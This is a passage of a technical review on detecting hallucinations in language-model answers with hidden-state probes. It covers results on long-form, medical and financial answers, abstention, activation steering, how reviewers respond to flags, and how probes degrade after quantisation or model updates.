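| LoRA, penalty for changed output | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The default setting, which most of the experiments use, adds a small amount of ordinary next-word training, but this did not protect answer quality. The last row instead uses a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the modified model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. This penalty preserved answer quality and lowered AUROC by only 0.004. Obeso and colleagues recommend this version, and a company using adapters would have little reason to choose another. The headline LoRA scores come from the default setting, but on this evidence the KL version would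 score almost as well.

The adapters sometimes improved the output. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B confidently named the wrong referee for a match. With the adapters, its answer still named a wrong referee but included a caveat that it couldn't confirm the name. These examples are anecdotal, and the change appeared only when the probe read the last layer.

### Results on long answers, medicine and mathematics

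The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each had its own probes, trained on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models, including some short trivia answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with recall at a threshold that flags 10% of correct items.

| Test | Best token-probability method | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Recall, linear | Recall, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
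| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 65% | 72% |
| HealthBench (medical) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 65% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% | 95% |
| MATH | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 69% | 65% |

Both probes far outperformed the alternatives on long answers. Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy for this test by cutting the answer off just before each entity, having the model write ten continuations, and measuring how much their meanings varied. One likely reason for its low score is that an open-ended answer can continue correctly in many ways. A biography may next mention a prize, a marriage or a book, and this variety raises the measured uncertainty even if every version is true. Asking the model whether one of its sentences contained a hallucination was no better on long answers, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68, though it reached 0.81 to 0.89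 on trivia.

*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) is less negative about methods that sample several answers, which performed about as well as its probes. The probes used up to 100 times less computation. The tests covered open models with up to 405 billion parameters.

HealthBench consists of medical conversations, and none of its prompts were in the training data. The probes did as well on it as on LongFact. This shows that they can handle a new style of question, but HealthBench didn't test them on a new subject, because LongFact++ also covered medicine. The test also excluded multi-turn and non-English conversations.

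The mathematical test is a bigger departure because MATH problems ask for a worked solution, and the errors are mostly faulty steps. With no entities to score, Obeso and colleagues took the highest token score in the whole solution and checked whether it predicted a wrong final answer. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, which have more chances of containing a high score, so length may account for part of the result. The token-probability methods had the same advantage, but the linear probe still beat the better of them by 0.08. On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe scored 0.85, no better than semantic entropy, so the evidence for a general signal of correctness comes mostly from the larger model.

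The trivia scores are high partly because the test is easy. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Servedio and colleagues had kept the questions in between, and on those SAPLMA did little better than guessing, though the models were older and smaller.

Short answers take much less work to label than long ones, because an answer key replaces dozens of web searches. Obeso and colleagues therefore tried training linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia alone. On long answers, these probes scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than probes trained on long answers, no matter how many trivia examples they were trained on. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of the trivia-trained probes on trivia. A team whose product writes long answers will therefore need labeled long answers, though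 perhaps not very many. LoRA probes for three other models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, scored 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact after training on 2,000 long answers each.

### What 70% recall means in a product

On long answers, the best probes catch about 70% of the hallucinated entities while flagging 10% of the correct ones. The precision of the flags also depends on the base rate of hallucinated entities. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic rate for prompts of this kind, based on nearly five million labelled entities in answers that Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, wrote to the LongFact++ questions. Of these entities, 22.9% were unsupported and 11.6% unverifiable, so the base rate by the definition above is about 35%.

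The table applies the 70% recall and 10% false positive rate to 1,000 entities at this base rate and at two lower ones.

| Base rate | Wrong entities | Wrong and flagged | Correct but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 350 | 245 | 65 | 79% |
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 2% | 20 | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |

When 35% of entities are invented, about four flags in five are right, but when only 2% are, seven flags in eight are false alarms. The 35% rate came from a 12-billion-parameter model told to give as many details as it can, and a more capable model answering everyday questions may well be closer to the lower rates. As models improve, each flag therefore becomes less reliable unless the detector's false positive rate falls too. For half of the flags to be right at a base rate of 2%, the detector would have to keep its 70% recall while flagging only 1.4% of correct entities.

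Long answers also get more false flags. An answer with 40 entities, all correct, gets four on average. If false flags were independent of one another, only about 1.5% of such answers would have none. A product therefore can't treat every long answer with a flag as unreliable, because nearly all long answers would have one.

Answers from Gemma 3 12B contained on average about 42 supported entities and 22 that were not supported. At the same rates, a reader would see about 20 marked details, 16 of them correctly marked, and 6 or 7 errors would be left unmarked. A professional reviewer, for instance, could reasonably use the marks to decide what to check first, but a reader could not assume that the unmarked details were correct.

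### Stopping and abstaining

A token-level detector can also be used to stop an answer before it is finished. Obeso and colleagues tested selective answering, in which the system checks the probe's score as the model writes. If any token's score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the model and replies "I don't know" or something similar. They used LoRA probes trained with the penalty for changing the model's output, and ran the test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for these models.

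With the threshold at 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but it answered only 19.1% of them instead of 76.1%. Out of 1,000 questions, that means:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the detector | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the detector | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The detector removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the correct ones. It removed a little under half of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, 61% from Gemma 2 9B, and 71% from Qwen 2.5 7B.

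For Llama 3.3 70B, the system loses 116 correct answers and avoids 454 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. If a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, refusing every question would be better still, because half the answers are wrong even with the detector. With a model that is usually right, the system would avoid fewer wrong answers for each correct one it lost, because there would be fewer wrong answers to remove.

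This form of selective answering also makes sense only for short answers. With a false positive rate of 10% per entity, the system would stop almost every long answer early, even accurate ones.

A system can abstain less often by trying a second answer when the first is flagged. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, built a probe that gives a whole short answer a single score, using the hidden states of all layers at its last token. If the probe flags the first answer, the system generates a second one by a different method, and abstains only if the probe flags that too. In tests on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced abstentions by 24.5% on average compared with abstaining after the first flag, and the answers given remained about as reliable.

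Obeso and colleagues write that their detector's "practical reliability remains insufficient for production deployment", citing the 70% recall. They also call losing about half the correct answers impractical where users expect both accuracy and help. They see the work as a first step and say that better labels and better ways of responding to a flag are still needed, among other things.

### Later token-level detectors

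Later studies report higher scores, but none shows a clear improvement on the same test. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network trained on the same kind of annotated LongFact answers. On Qwen 2.5 7B, AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but recall at a 10% false positive rate, which matters more to a product, only rose from 69% to 70%.

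These scores also count each token separately instead of each entity. Most tokens in a long answer belong to no entity and are easy to classify as harmless, which can raise AUROC a good deal. Even the linear probe in this study scored 0.90, compared with 0.84 for the probe that Obeso and colleagues trained for the same model and scored by entity. The accuracy column also repeats the AUROC figures to the fourth decimal place, which would almost never happen with two different measures, so the results need some caution.

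A long chain of reasoning can contain errors even when it has no false names or dates. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) score each step and also keep a running score for the reasoning so far, because an early mistake can spoil later steps.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, mark faulty tokens in mathematical solutions without using the hidden states of the model that wrote them. Their detector, TokenHD, is a separate language model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that reads the finished text. On one set of 500 problems, the smallest version reached an F1 of 64 out of 100 on solutions with errors, compared with 55 for QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model prompted to find the errors. The 8-billion-parameter version scored only one point higher.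 The result shows that a small trained detector is a serious alternative to a probe when a product can wait for the full text, but not whether it is better or worse, because F1 on tokens can't be compared with recall on entities.

The best evidence about live use comes from Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models. They use one probe to find entities as the model writes, then a second to estimate whether each is hallucinated. The second probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on entities that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already marked out. In streaming use, where the first probe had to find the entities, the system had 85% precision and 56% recall.

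If between 23% and 35% of the entities were wrong, these figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 3 to 5%. An answer with 40 correct entities would then get one or two false flags instead of four, but the detector would miss more errors. If the scores for correct and wrong entities each follow a bell curve, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch about 47 to 57% of errors at the same false positive rates. The Goodfire system therefore seems about as accurate as the LoRA probes, or slightly better, even though it also had to find the entities. This comparison is rough because the models and labels differ.

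The larger advance is that the system prompts the model to keep, withdraw or correct each flagged detail, then inserts the result into the answer. Prasad and colleagues trained the model to do this, using further probes to reward good corrections, and chose the best of 32 attempts at each one with the probes. Hallucinations, as counted by Gemini, fell by 58%. The answers still contained 59 entities on average, compared with 64 before, so the model wasn't simply saying much less.

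Most of the reduction was indirect, because the model made fewer errors in what it wrote just after a correction appeared in its text. The system corrected 22% of the hallucinations it caught and properly withdrew 36%, but mishandled the other 42%. Repeated corrections occasionally caused the rest of the answer to break down. Gemini also supplied the labels for training the probes, so the 58% partly measures how well the system learned to pass Gemini's checks.

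## Financial and medical answers: what can be done with a flag

The Goodfire system responds to a flag by prompting the model to correct itself. A bank or hospital could instead send the doubtful answer to a person, or try to alter the model's activations so that the model answers correctly in the first place. Recent studies have tested both options on financial and medical questions, and so far the case for sending answers to a person is much stronger.

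### Wrong answers that the model repeats

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied errors that a model makes confidently, because readers and automatic filters are unlikely to catch them. Each prompt contained an excerpt from a company's financial filing, including a table, and a question about it. The model had to find up to three figures among many irrelevant ones, calculate a change, ratio or share, and answer with a single number.

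About 6,100 of the questions came from FinQA, whose questions financial analysts wrote about the filings of large American companies. Another 1,138 came from TAT-QA, where the questions are shorter and often need little more than finding the right entry in a table. Wang tested three small open models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with Qwen's reasoning mode switched off.

A program graded the answers, accepting any number within 2% of the reference answer. It also tried multiplying the model's number by 100, 0.01, 1,000 and 0.001, because filings mix percentages with decimals and thousands with millions. If the reference is 0.125, an answer of 12.4 (meant as a percentage) passes, but −12.5 fails because rescaling doesn't change the sign. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with at least 90% of the grades in a sample of 120, and Wang estimates that 4 to 6% of the labels are wrong. A bank with reference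 answers could label thousands of examples this way without paying annotators.

To measure confidence, Wang had the models answer each question eight more times with some randomness, and counted the original answer as confident if all eight matched it. On FinQA, 82% of Qwen's answers counted as confident, and 23% of those were wrong. For Llama, 36% counted as confident, and 15% of those were wrong.

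The probe is a logistic regression on hidden states from two thirds of the way up the model, averaged over the whole answer. Wang compared it with three scores based on token probabilities, P(True), and a trained classifier that combines those four scores. Wang kept all questions about the same filing together in either the training or the test data, because splitting them had inflated AUROC by up to 0.03. The table gives AUROCs on FinQA.

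| Model and answers | Best single output signal | Output signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.723 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-8B, confident | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all | 0.705 | 0.749 | 0.684 | 0.764 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, confident | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B, all | 0.657 | 0.724 | 0.720 | 0.776 |
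| Gemma-2-9B, confident | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The output signals lose most of their value on confident answers, because an answer that the model gives nine times out of nine tends to have a high probability whether it is right or wrong. The probe loses much less. However, a probe trained on a copy of Qwen with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.625 using only surface features of the text, so the baseline for the probe's scores is 0.625 rather than the usual 0.5. An AUROC of 0.77 is therefore a gain of about 0.14, not 0.27.

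Most of the probe's lead on confident answers is present before the model writes anything, so the probe must partly be recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong. This is not a problem when the aim is to decide which answers a person should check.

Wang also sorted the errors by type, using FinQA's record of how to calculate each answer. Computation errors were the largest group of confident errors, at 38 to 53% depending on the model. In these, the model found the right numbers but applied the wrong operation or made an arithmetic mistake. The probe scored 0.70 to 0.74 on computation errors, and the combined output signals scored 0.50 to 0.56. On sign errors, which can turn a fall in revenue into a rise, the probe scored 0.74 to 0.81 and the output signals 0.47 to 0.61. The gap was smaller when the model had read the wrong row or year. Wang did not test a checker that reads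 the model's written working, which might catch many of the same mistakes.

The results on TAT-QA are weaker. Over all answers, the probe and the combined output signals performed about equally well. Among confident answers, the probe beat the best single output signal by 0.06 to 0.12. However, each model had only 44 to 74 confident errors, and for two of the three models the lead could be due to chance. A probe trained on one benchmark and tested on the other scored 0.07 to 0.16 lower and usually did worse than the output signals. A bank would therefore have to train a probe on the kind of questions it handles.

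### Fifty checks for a thousand answers

Wang proposes using the probe to rank answers for review. The reviewer starts with the most suspicious answer and works down the list until time runs out. This requires only a reasonable ordering, not a threshold or accurate probabilities. Wang states that the monitor does not certify the answers the reviewer doesn't reach.

Suppose a reviewer can check 50 of 1,000 confident answers from Qwen3-8B to FinQA questions, and about 230 of the 1,000 are wrong. Wang reports a precision of 79% and a recall of 17% when 5% of answers are reviewed, so the reviewer would find 39 or 40 wrong answers, compared with about 12 if the 50 were picked at random. The other 950 answers would still contain about 190 errors, an error rate of 20%, down only slightly from 23%.

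In live use, separating out the confident answers would mean generating eight more answers to each question. Wang therefore also ranked all answers together, confident or not, with budgets of 10% and up. Qwen gets about 301 of 1,000 FinQA questions wrong, which gives these approximate counts:

| Answers reviewed | Errors among them, probe | Errors among them, P(True) | Errors among them, random choice | Error rate of the rest, probe |
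|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 | 66 | 30 | 24% |
| 200 | 135 | 111 | 60 | 21% |
| 300 | 175 | 151 | 90 | 18% |

The first 100 of these contain 81 errors, so a reviewer with time for only 50 would probably see at least 40. The second hundred adds 54 errors and the third 40, compared with 30 for a hundred picked at random. A manager can use these figures to judge whether another reviewer is worth the cost. Even after 300 checks, nearly one in five of the remaining answers is wrong, so nobody should treat them as approved.

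With a more accurate model, a smaller share of the flagged answers would be wrong. If 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, a detector with the first example's recall of 17% and false positive rate of 1.4% would flag 8 or 9 wrong answers and 13 correct ones.

The probe's advantage over output signals also depends on the model. At a 20% budget, the probe caught 44% of Gemma's errors and the combined output signals caught 38%, but on Llama each caught 38%. A company should make this comparison on its own model first. If the model is closed, the company can use only the output signals.

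### How well the medical detectors work

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA had extra training on medical text, while Llama-3.1-8B is a general model. The questions came from two collections of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, and from two versions of PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Experts labelled one version, and the other was generated automatically.

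The probe is again a logistic regression, but its inputs are the activations of individual neurons in one layer's feed-forward network, taken around the start of the answer. Pooled over all four datasets, its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for SAPLMA.

These figures have the same problem as the pooled RAGTruth scores. A probe could score well by recognising which dataset a question came from, because Meditron got 74% of the MedQA-USMLE questions wrong but only 5% of the automatically generated PubMedQA ones. The third column below gives the AUROC of a rule that scores every answer only by its dataset's overall error rate, calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers that Vankadaru and colleagues report.

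| Model | Probe, pooled | Dataset rule, pooled | Probe, MedMCQA only | Probe, MedQA-USMLE only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the rule does almost as well as the probe, and on the exam questions alone their probes are not much better than guessing. The Llama probe is much better than the rule and still performs well within each exam. All the probes did better on the research questions, scoring 0.72 to 0.97, though the automatically generated set contains few errors. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained a probe on exam questions and tested it on the expert-labelled research questions, it scored between 0.45 and 0.63.

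Catching most errors would also take a lot of reviewing. Llama gets 208 of 1,000 pooled questions wrong. To catch 90% of those errors, its detector would have to flag 452 answers, 265 of which are correct. To catch half of the errors, or 104, it would have to flag about 178 answers.

### Pushing the activations towards the truth

If a probe finds a direction that separates wrong answers from right ones, it is natural to try moving the model along it. This is called steering. While the model is working, a program replaces the activations h with

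h + α·v

where v is usually the arrow from the average wrong answer to the average right one, and α sets the strength of the push. An earlier method of this kind, called Inference-Time Intervention, had improved answers on TruthfulQA in 2023, which led many researchers to expect that a direction that detects errors could also correct them.

Vankadaru and colleagues tried steering three targets in a single layer: the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output, the main direction of variation in the activations, and the direction between the average activations. They compared these with steering random neurons, steering along unrelated directions, and not steering. On their measure of how much the output moved, the selected neurons scored 0.012 and random ones 0.008, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger steering did not make correct answers more likely. Targeted steering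 had no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

Some of those 16 tests were unlikely to detect an effect because they included so few errors. Llama made only 89 errors on the automatically generated questions, and Vankadaru and colleagues used a fifth of the data for testing, so the test set contained about 18 errors. The result is more convincing for the exam questions, where each model had hundreds of errors to correct.

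*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 500 general trivia questions, using seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers added the arrow to the hidden state at one layer, just before the first token of the answer, at three strengths in each direction. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

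On five of the seven models, Roy and colleagues' probes were also worse at detection than the probability the model gave its own answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scored 0.671 and the probability scored 0.752. Wang found the opposite, but trivia answers are short, and token probabilities tend to work well on short answers. Roy and colleagues also read a single token and trained on 500 examples, whereas Wang averaged over the answer and trained on thousands. Roy and colleagues see the probe's main use as a warning before the model starts to answer.

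Steering has worked a little better in medical triage. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, asking which needed urgent attention. The model identified 65 of the 144 urgent cases (45%). A probe separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The paper describes the difference between the probe's 98% and the model's 45% as a gap between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

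That gap is smaller than it looks. AUROC and recall measure different things, so the difference between them means little. A keyword search graded the replies, and a more lenient version raised the model's recall from 45% to 73%. The test set also combines 200 physician-written cases, two thirds of them urgent, with 200 real messages, only 6% of them urgent. A rule that called every physician-written case urgent and every real message not urgent would therefore reach an AUROC of 0.83.

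The strongest push fixed 19 of the 79 missed cases and spoiled 4 of the 65 that the model had caught. At a tenth of that strength, it fixed 5 and spoiled 5, while a push in a random direction fixed 7 and spoiled 7. Basu and colleagues also tried changing sparse autoencoder features, which had no effect on any reply. In another model, built to reason through named medical concepts, changing the concepts fixed 17 of 85 missed cases but spoiled 25 of 47 correct ones. Their main comparison counts only the urgent cases, so we can't tell from it whether the strongest push also raised false alarms among the 256 harmless ones.

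The zeros that Roy and colleagues report look odd next to the random push's results, because almost any disturbance should correct a few answers by luck. They also got zero when they sampled tokens partly at random, which usually corrects some wrong trivia answers by itself. They don't report how often their push changed an answer at all, so it may have been too weak, or a technical fault may have stopped it from reaching the model. The medical study is better evidence that steering fails, because it measured the change and compared it with controls.

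### Why a good predictor can be a useless lever

A direction can predict errors without helping to cause them. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first measures how obscure the question is, and the second determines which year the model writes. The model gets most obscure questions wrong, so the first number averages 3 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. A probe trained on these answers will rely on the first number. Steering that number from 3 to 1 lowers the probe's score, but the model still writes the same wrong year because the second number hasn't changed.

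If h is the hidden state and u·h measures how much higher the model scores the right token than the wrong one, then steering by adding αv to h, where v is the probe's direction, changes that gap by α(u·v). When u and v are at right angles, the gap doesn't change, however well v separates right answers from wrong ones. A team can't use the same probe to check whether steering worked, because steering lowers the probe's score even when the answer stays wrong.

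The information is also spread widely through the model. For BioMistral, a probe on 500 random neurons scored 0.807, nearly matching the best probe's 0.808, so altering one group of neurons leaves many others with the same signal. Later layers may also undo a change made in an earlier one, which is how Basu and colleagues explain the failure of their sparse autoencoder features.

Finally, steering applies the same direction to every question, although the right answer is different each time. Moving away from "wrong" does not supply a missing date or pick out the correct option among four. In triage the correction is always to call the case urgent, which may be why steering did best there.

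All these failures occurred when changing one layer of a small model. Vankadaru and colleagues suggest changing several layers at once, or targeting whole groups of directions or the connected components that produce an answer. Roy and colleagues also suggest intervening at several tokens and switching off single attention heads. Basu and colleagues propose retraining the model to change how it produces answers, instead of intervening afterwards. None of the three studies tried any of these methods. A detector can also help correct answers without steering. Orgad and colleagues, for example, used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers.

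For their own task, Basu and colleagues suggest that the probe could flag cases for a person to review.

### What people do with warnings

The counts for Wang's reviewer are right only if the reviewer recognises the error in each wrong answer, which trained professionals often fail to do. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each received six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For one group, ChatGPT's suggestions contained serious errors, inserted deliberately and without warning. About 70% of the physicians consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

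Highlighting doubtful words can help translators catch errors. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw plain text. The others saw highlights from a trained error detector, from the translation model's own uncertainty, or from the edits of three earlier translators, which stood in for a nearly ideal detector. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these than translators without.

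Most of the translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and even the nearly ideal highlights got a poor reception. One translator called them "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". The highlights didn't consistently speed up the work either. With the automatic highlights, translators changed only 20 to 28% of the marked text, so they ignored or rejected most of it.

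Translators' reactions to the highlights also differed by language. Italian translators with highlights edited more than twice as much as those without, while Dutch translators with highlights edited a third less. Each group had only three translators per language, so some of this may reflect individual differences, but Sarti and colleagues found the pattern in all of them. A company can't assume a display that works for one team will work for another.

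A more serious risk is that people become less careful with unmarked text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and task monitoring have found that users overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a detector that reads hidden states and marks doubtful passages, warns that readers may assume unmarked text has been checked. The danger is greatest for confident errors, which the detector is likely to miss because it is trained on disagreement between repeated answers. The paper recommends against any design that implies unmarked text has been verified.

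Flags could do harm if they make readers less careful with unflagged text, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader without flags catches 30% of errors. With flags, the reader catches 80% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the others. If the detector flags 45 of 100 errors, the reader catches 36 + 5.5 = 41.5 on average, more than the 30 caught without flags. If it flags only 17, the reader catches 13.6 + 8.3, or about 22, which is fewer than without flags. With these numbers, the detector's recall must be at least about 29% for the reader to catch as many errors as without it.

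Signs that an answer is reliable can strongly influence experts. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Physicians who were right at first but then received wrong advice kept their answer 92% of the time when the advice came without a supporting source, but only 35% of the time when they judged that a cited source supported it. The study did not assign citations at random, so the wrong advice with supporting sources may have been more convincing for other reasons. Still, the absence of a flag on a wrong answer could give users the same kind of false reassurance.

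*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, while explanations made them more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Visible contradictions in an explanation also reduced trust in wrong answers. A flag that points to the conflicting figure in a filing may therefore be more useful than a score alone, although a probe can't supply that figure by itself.

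None of these experiments gave people flags from a hidden-state detector, so the effect of such flags on reviewers is unknown. A trial could adapt the design of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each piece of advice, based on evaluations by other language models. The new trial could replace that rating with a probe's score and separately count the flagged and unflagged errors that physicians catch. This would show whether they check flagged answers more carefully but unflagged ones less carefully.

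## Access to hidden states, and detectors for closed models

Wang could train probes on financial answers because the study used open models. A bank that uses a closed model needs another way to build a detector.

### Who can read what

Dubanowska and colleagues sort detectors by the access they need. Black-box detectors use only the prompt and the answer, grey-box detectors also use measures of uncertainty such as token probabilities, and white-box detectors read the model's internals. Which kinds someone can use depends on who runs the model.

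| Who | Hidden states | Token probabilities | Detectors they can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Yes | Yes | Any |
| An organisation running open weights | Yes, if its serving software can export them | Yes | Any |
| A customer of a hosted open model | Only by running a copy of the model | From the copy, and perhaps from the host | Any, at the cost of running the copy |
| A customer of a closed model | No | Depends on the interface and the model | Text-only checks, repeated answers, sometimes token probabilities |

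An organisation that runs an open-weight model has almost the same access to its hidden states as the developer. The main obstacle is software. Research code can usually return hidden states through an option, but software built to serve many users quickly may need changes before it can pass hidden states from a middle layer to a probe.

A customer who rents an open model from a hosting company can download the same weights and run the finished answer through them. A model computes essentially the same hidden states when processing a text as when generating it, so a probe can work on the copy. The copy must match the hosted version, including any compression the host applies, and must receive the same prompt, including any hidden instructions.

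O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) say in *A Single Direction of Truth* that it is unrealistic to assume access to a closed model's parameters and raw token scores. This is slightly too pessimistic about token scores, since some commercial interfaces have returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens. But availability can vary between models from the same vendor, so customers have to check the documentation for the exact model they use. Even when available, token probabilities are mainly useful for short answers.

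### Why a probe fits only one model

Each weight in a probe applies to one entry of the hidden state. In the earlier two-number example, correct answers averaged (1, 2), wrong ones averaged (3, 1), and the probe used w = (2, −1) and b = −2.5. Suppose another model computes the same two numbers but stores them in the opposite order. Its correct answers average (2, 1), so the old probe's sum is 4 − 1 − 2.5 = 0.5 and its estimated chance of an error is 62%. Its wrong answers average (1, 3), which gives a sum of −3.5 and an estimate of 3%. The old probe therefore rates correct answers as more likely to be wrong, even though the new model's hidden states separate correct and wrong answers just as well.

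A probe trained on one model often can't be applied to another because their hidden states differ in length. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state and Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584. Layers of the same model have hidden states of equal length but can arrange information differently, so a probe trained on layer 15 may fail on layer 25.

Numerical precision also matters, because reducing the precision of a model's weights slightly alters every hidden state. Developers commonly store weights with 16 bits per number, and many operators compress them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory (quantisation). The truth signal can remain after compression, since Aiersilan's high-scoring probes all read models compressed to 4 bits. But those probes were also trained on the compressed models, so their scores don't show whether a probe trained at one precision works at another.

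The evidence is mixed on how much a change in numerical precision harms a detector. *Grounding Probes* reports that its detector lost between 0.02 and 0.16 AUROC when training and testing accidentally used different precisions during development. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested quantisation deliberately and found median losses of only 0.002 to 0.006. Of 840 tests, 1.9% showed a loss of 0.05 or more.

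Duan's probes checked the prompt for harmful requests, personal information and similar features, whereas the other detector checked the answer for unsupported details. Those details may leave a weaker signal in the hidden states, one that small numerical changes disturb more easily. The accidental losses also didn't come from a controlled experiment, so something else may have contributed. The safe course is to train the probe on the exact compressed version of the model that the product runs.

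### What a model update does to a probe

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, does more damage than quantisation. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then left the probes unchanged while the models were updated.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share of tests losing 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Compression to 8 or 4 bits | −0.002 | 1.5% |
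| Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters | −0.037 | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with adapters on a 4-bit model | −0.057 | 54% |

The damage varied by target. Across all the updates, probes for personal information lost 0.05 or more in 57% of tests, while probes for whether the model would comply with or refuse a request lost that much in only 8%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same general pattern, in which standard probes degrade after training that teaches a model to refuse requests, but not after quantisation alone.

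New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still in the hidden states, but in a different direction. A developer can therefore repair an old probe without new labels by running the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, fitting a formula that converts the new hidden states into the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. Duan tried this on 111 stale probes, and all of them regained at least half of the lost AUROC or got back above 0.70.

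A probe can stop working if its model is trained further. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps. Rotating the hidden states back recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the training had done more than rotate them.

A probe can also keep its AUROC and still fail in use. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes for harmful prompts to flag 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the models with later public versions. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so 10,000 harmless prompts would produce about 1,500 false flags instead of about 100. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in these tests.

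AUROC misses such a change because it ignores the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, raising them all by 1.3 standard deviations is enough to produce the worst case, yet AUROC stays the same if the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount. Conversion doesn't reliably fix this. With one common type of conversion formula, the false positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all of Shire and Kim's tests, so the team also has to reset the threshold.

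None of these update studies tested a truthfulness detector, so the losses may be larger or smaller for one. The same mechanism still applies, because a truthfulness probe also depends on the directions in one version of one model.

### Reading someone else's answer

A company that can't read its model's hidden states can give the finished answer to a second model, called an observer, and read the observer's hidden states instead. The company chooses the observer and can keep it unchanged for years, even if the vendor changes the model that writes the answers.

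O'Neill and colleagues tested this in 2025, mostly with Google's open Gemma 2 models as observers. The observer processed a source text followed by a continuation, and a linear probe took the observer's hidden state at the final full stop as input. For news summaries, GPT-4.1 wrote the continuations, some faithful to the article and some with an invented detail. The probe's F1 reached 0.97 to 0.99. A probe trained on one news collection performed almost as well on another.

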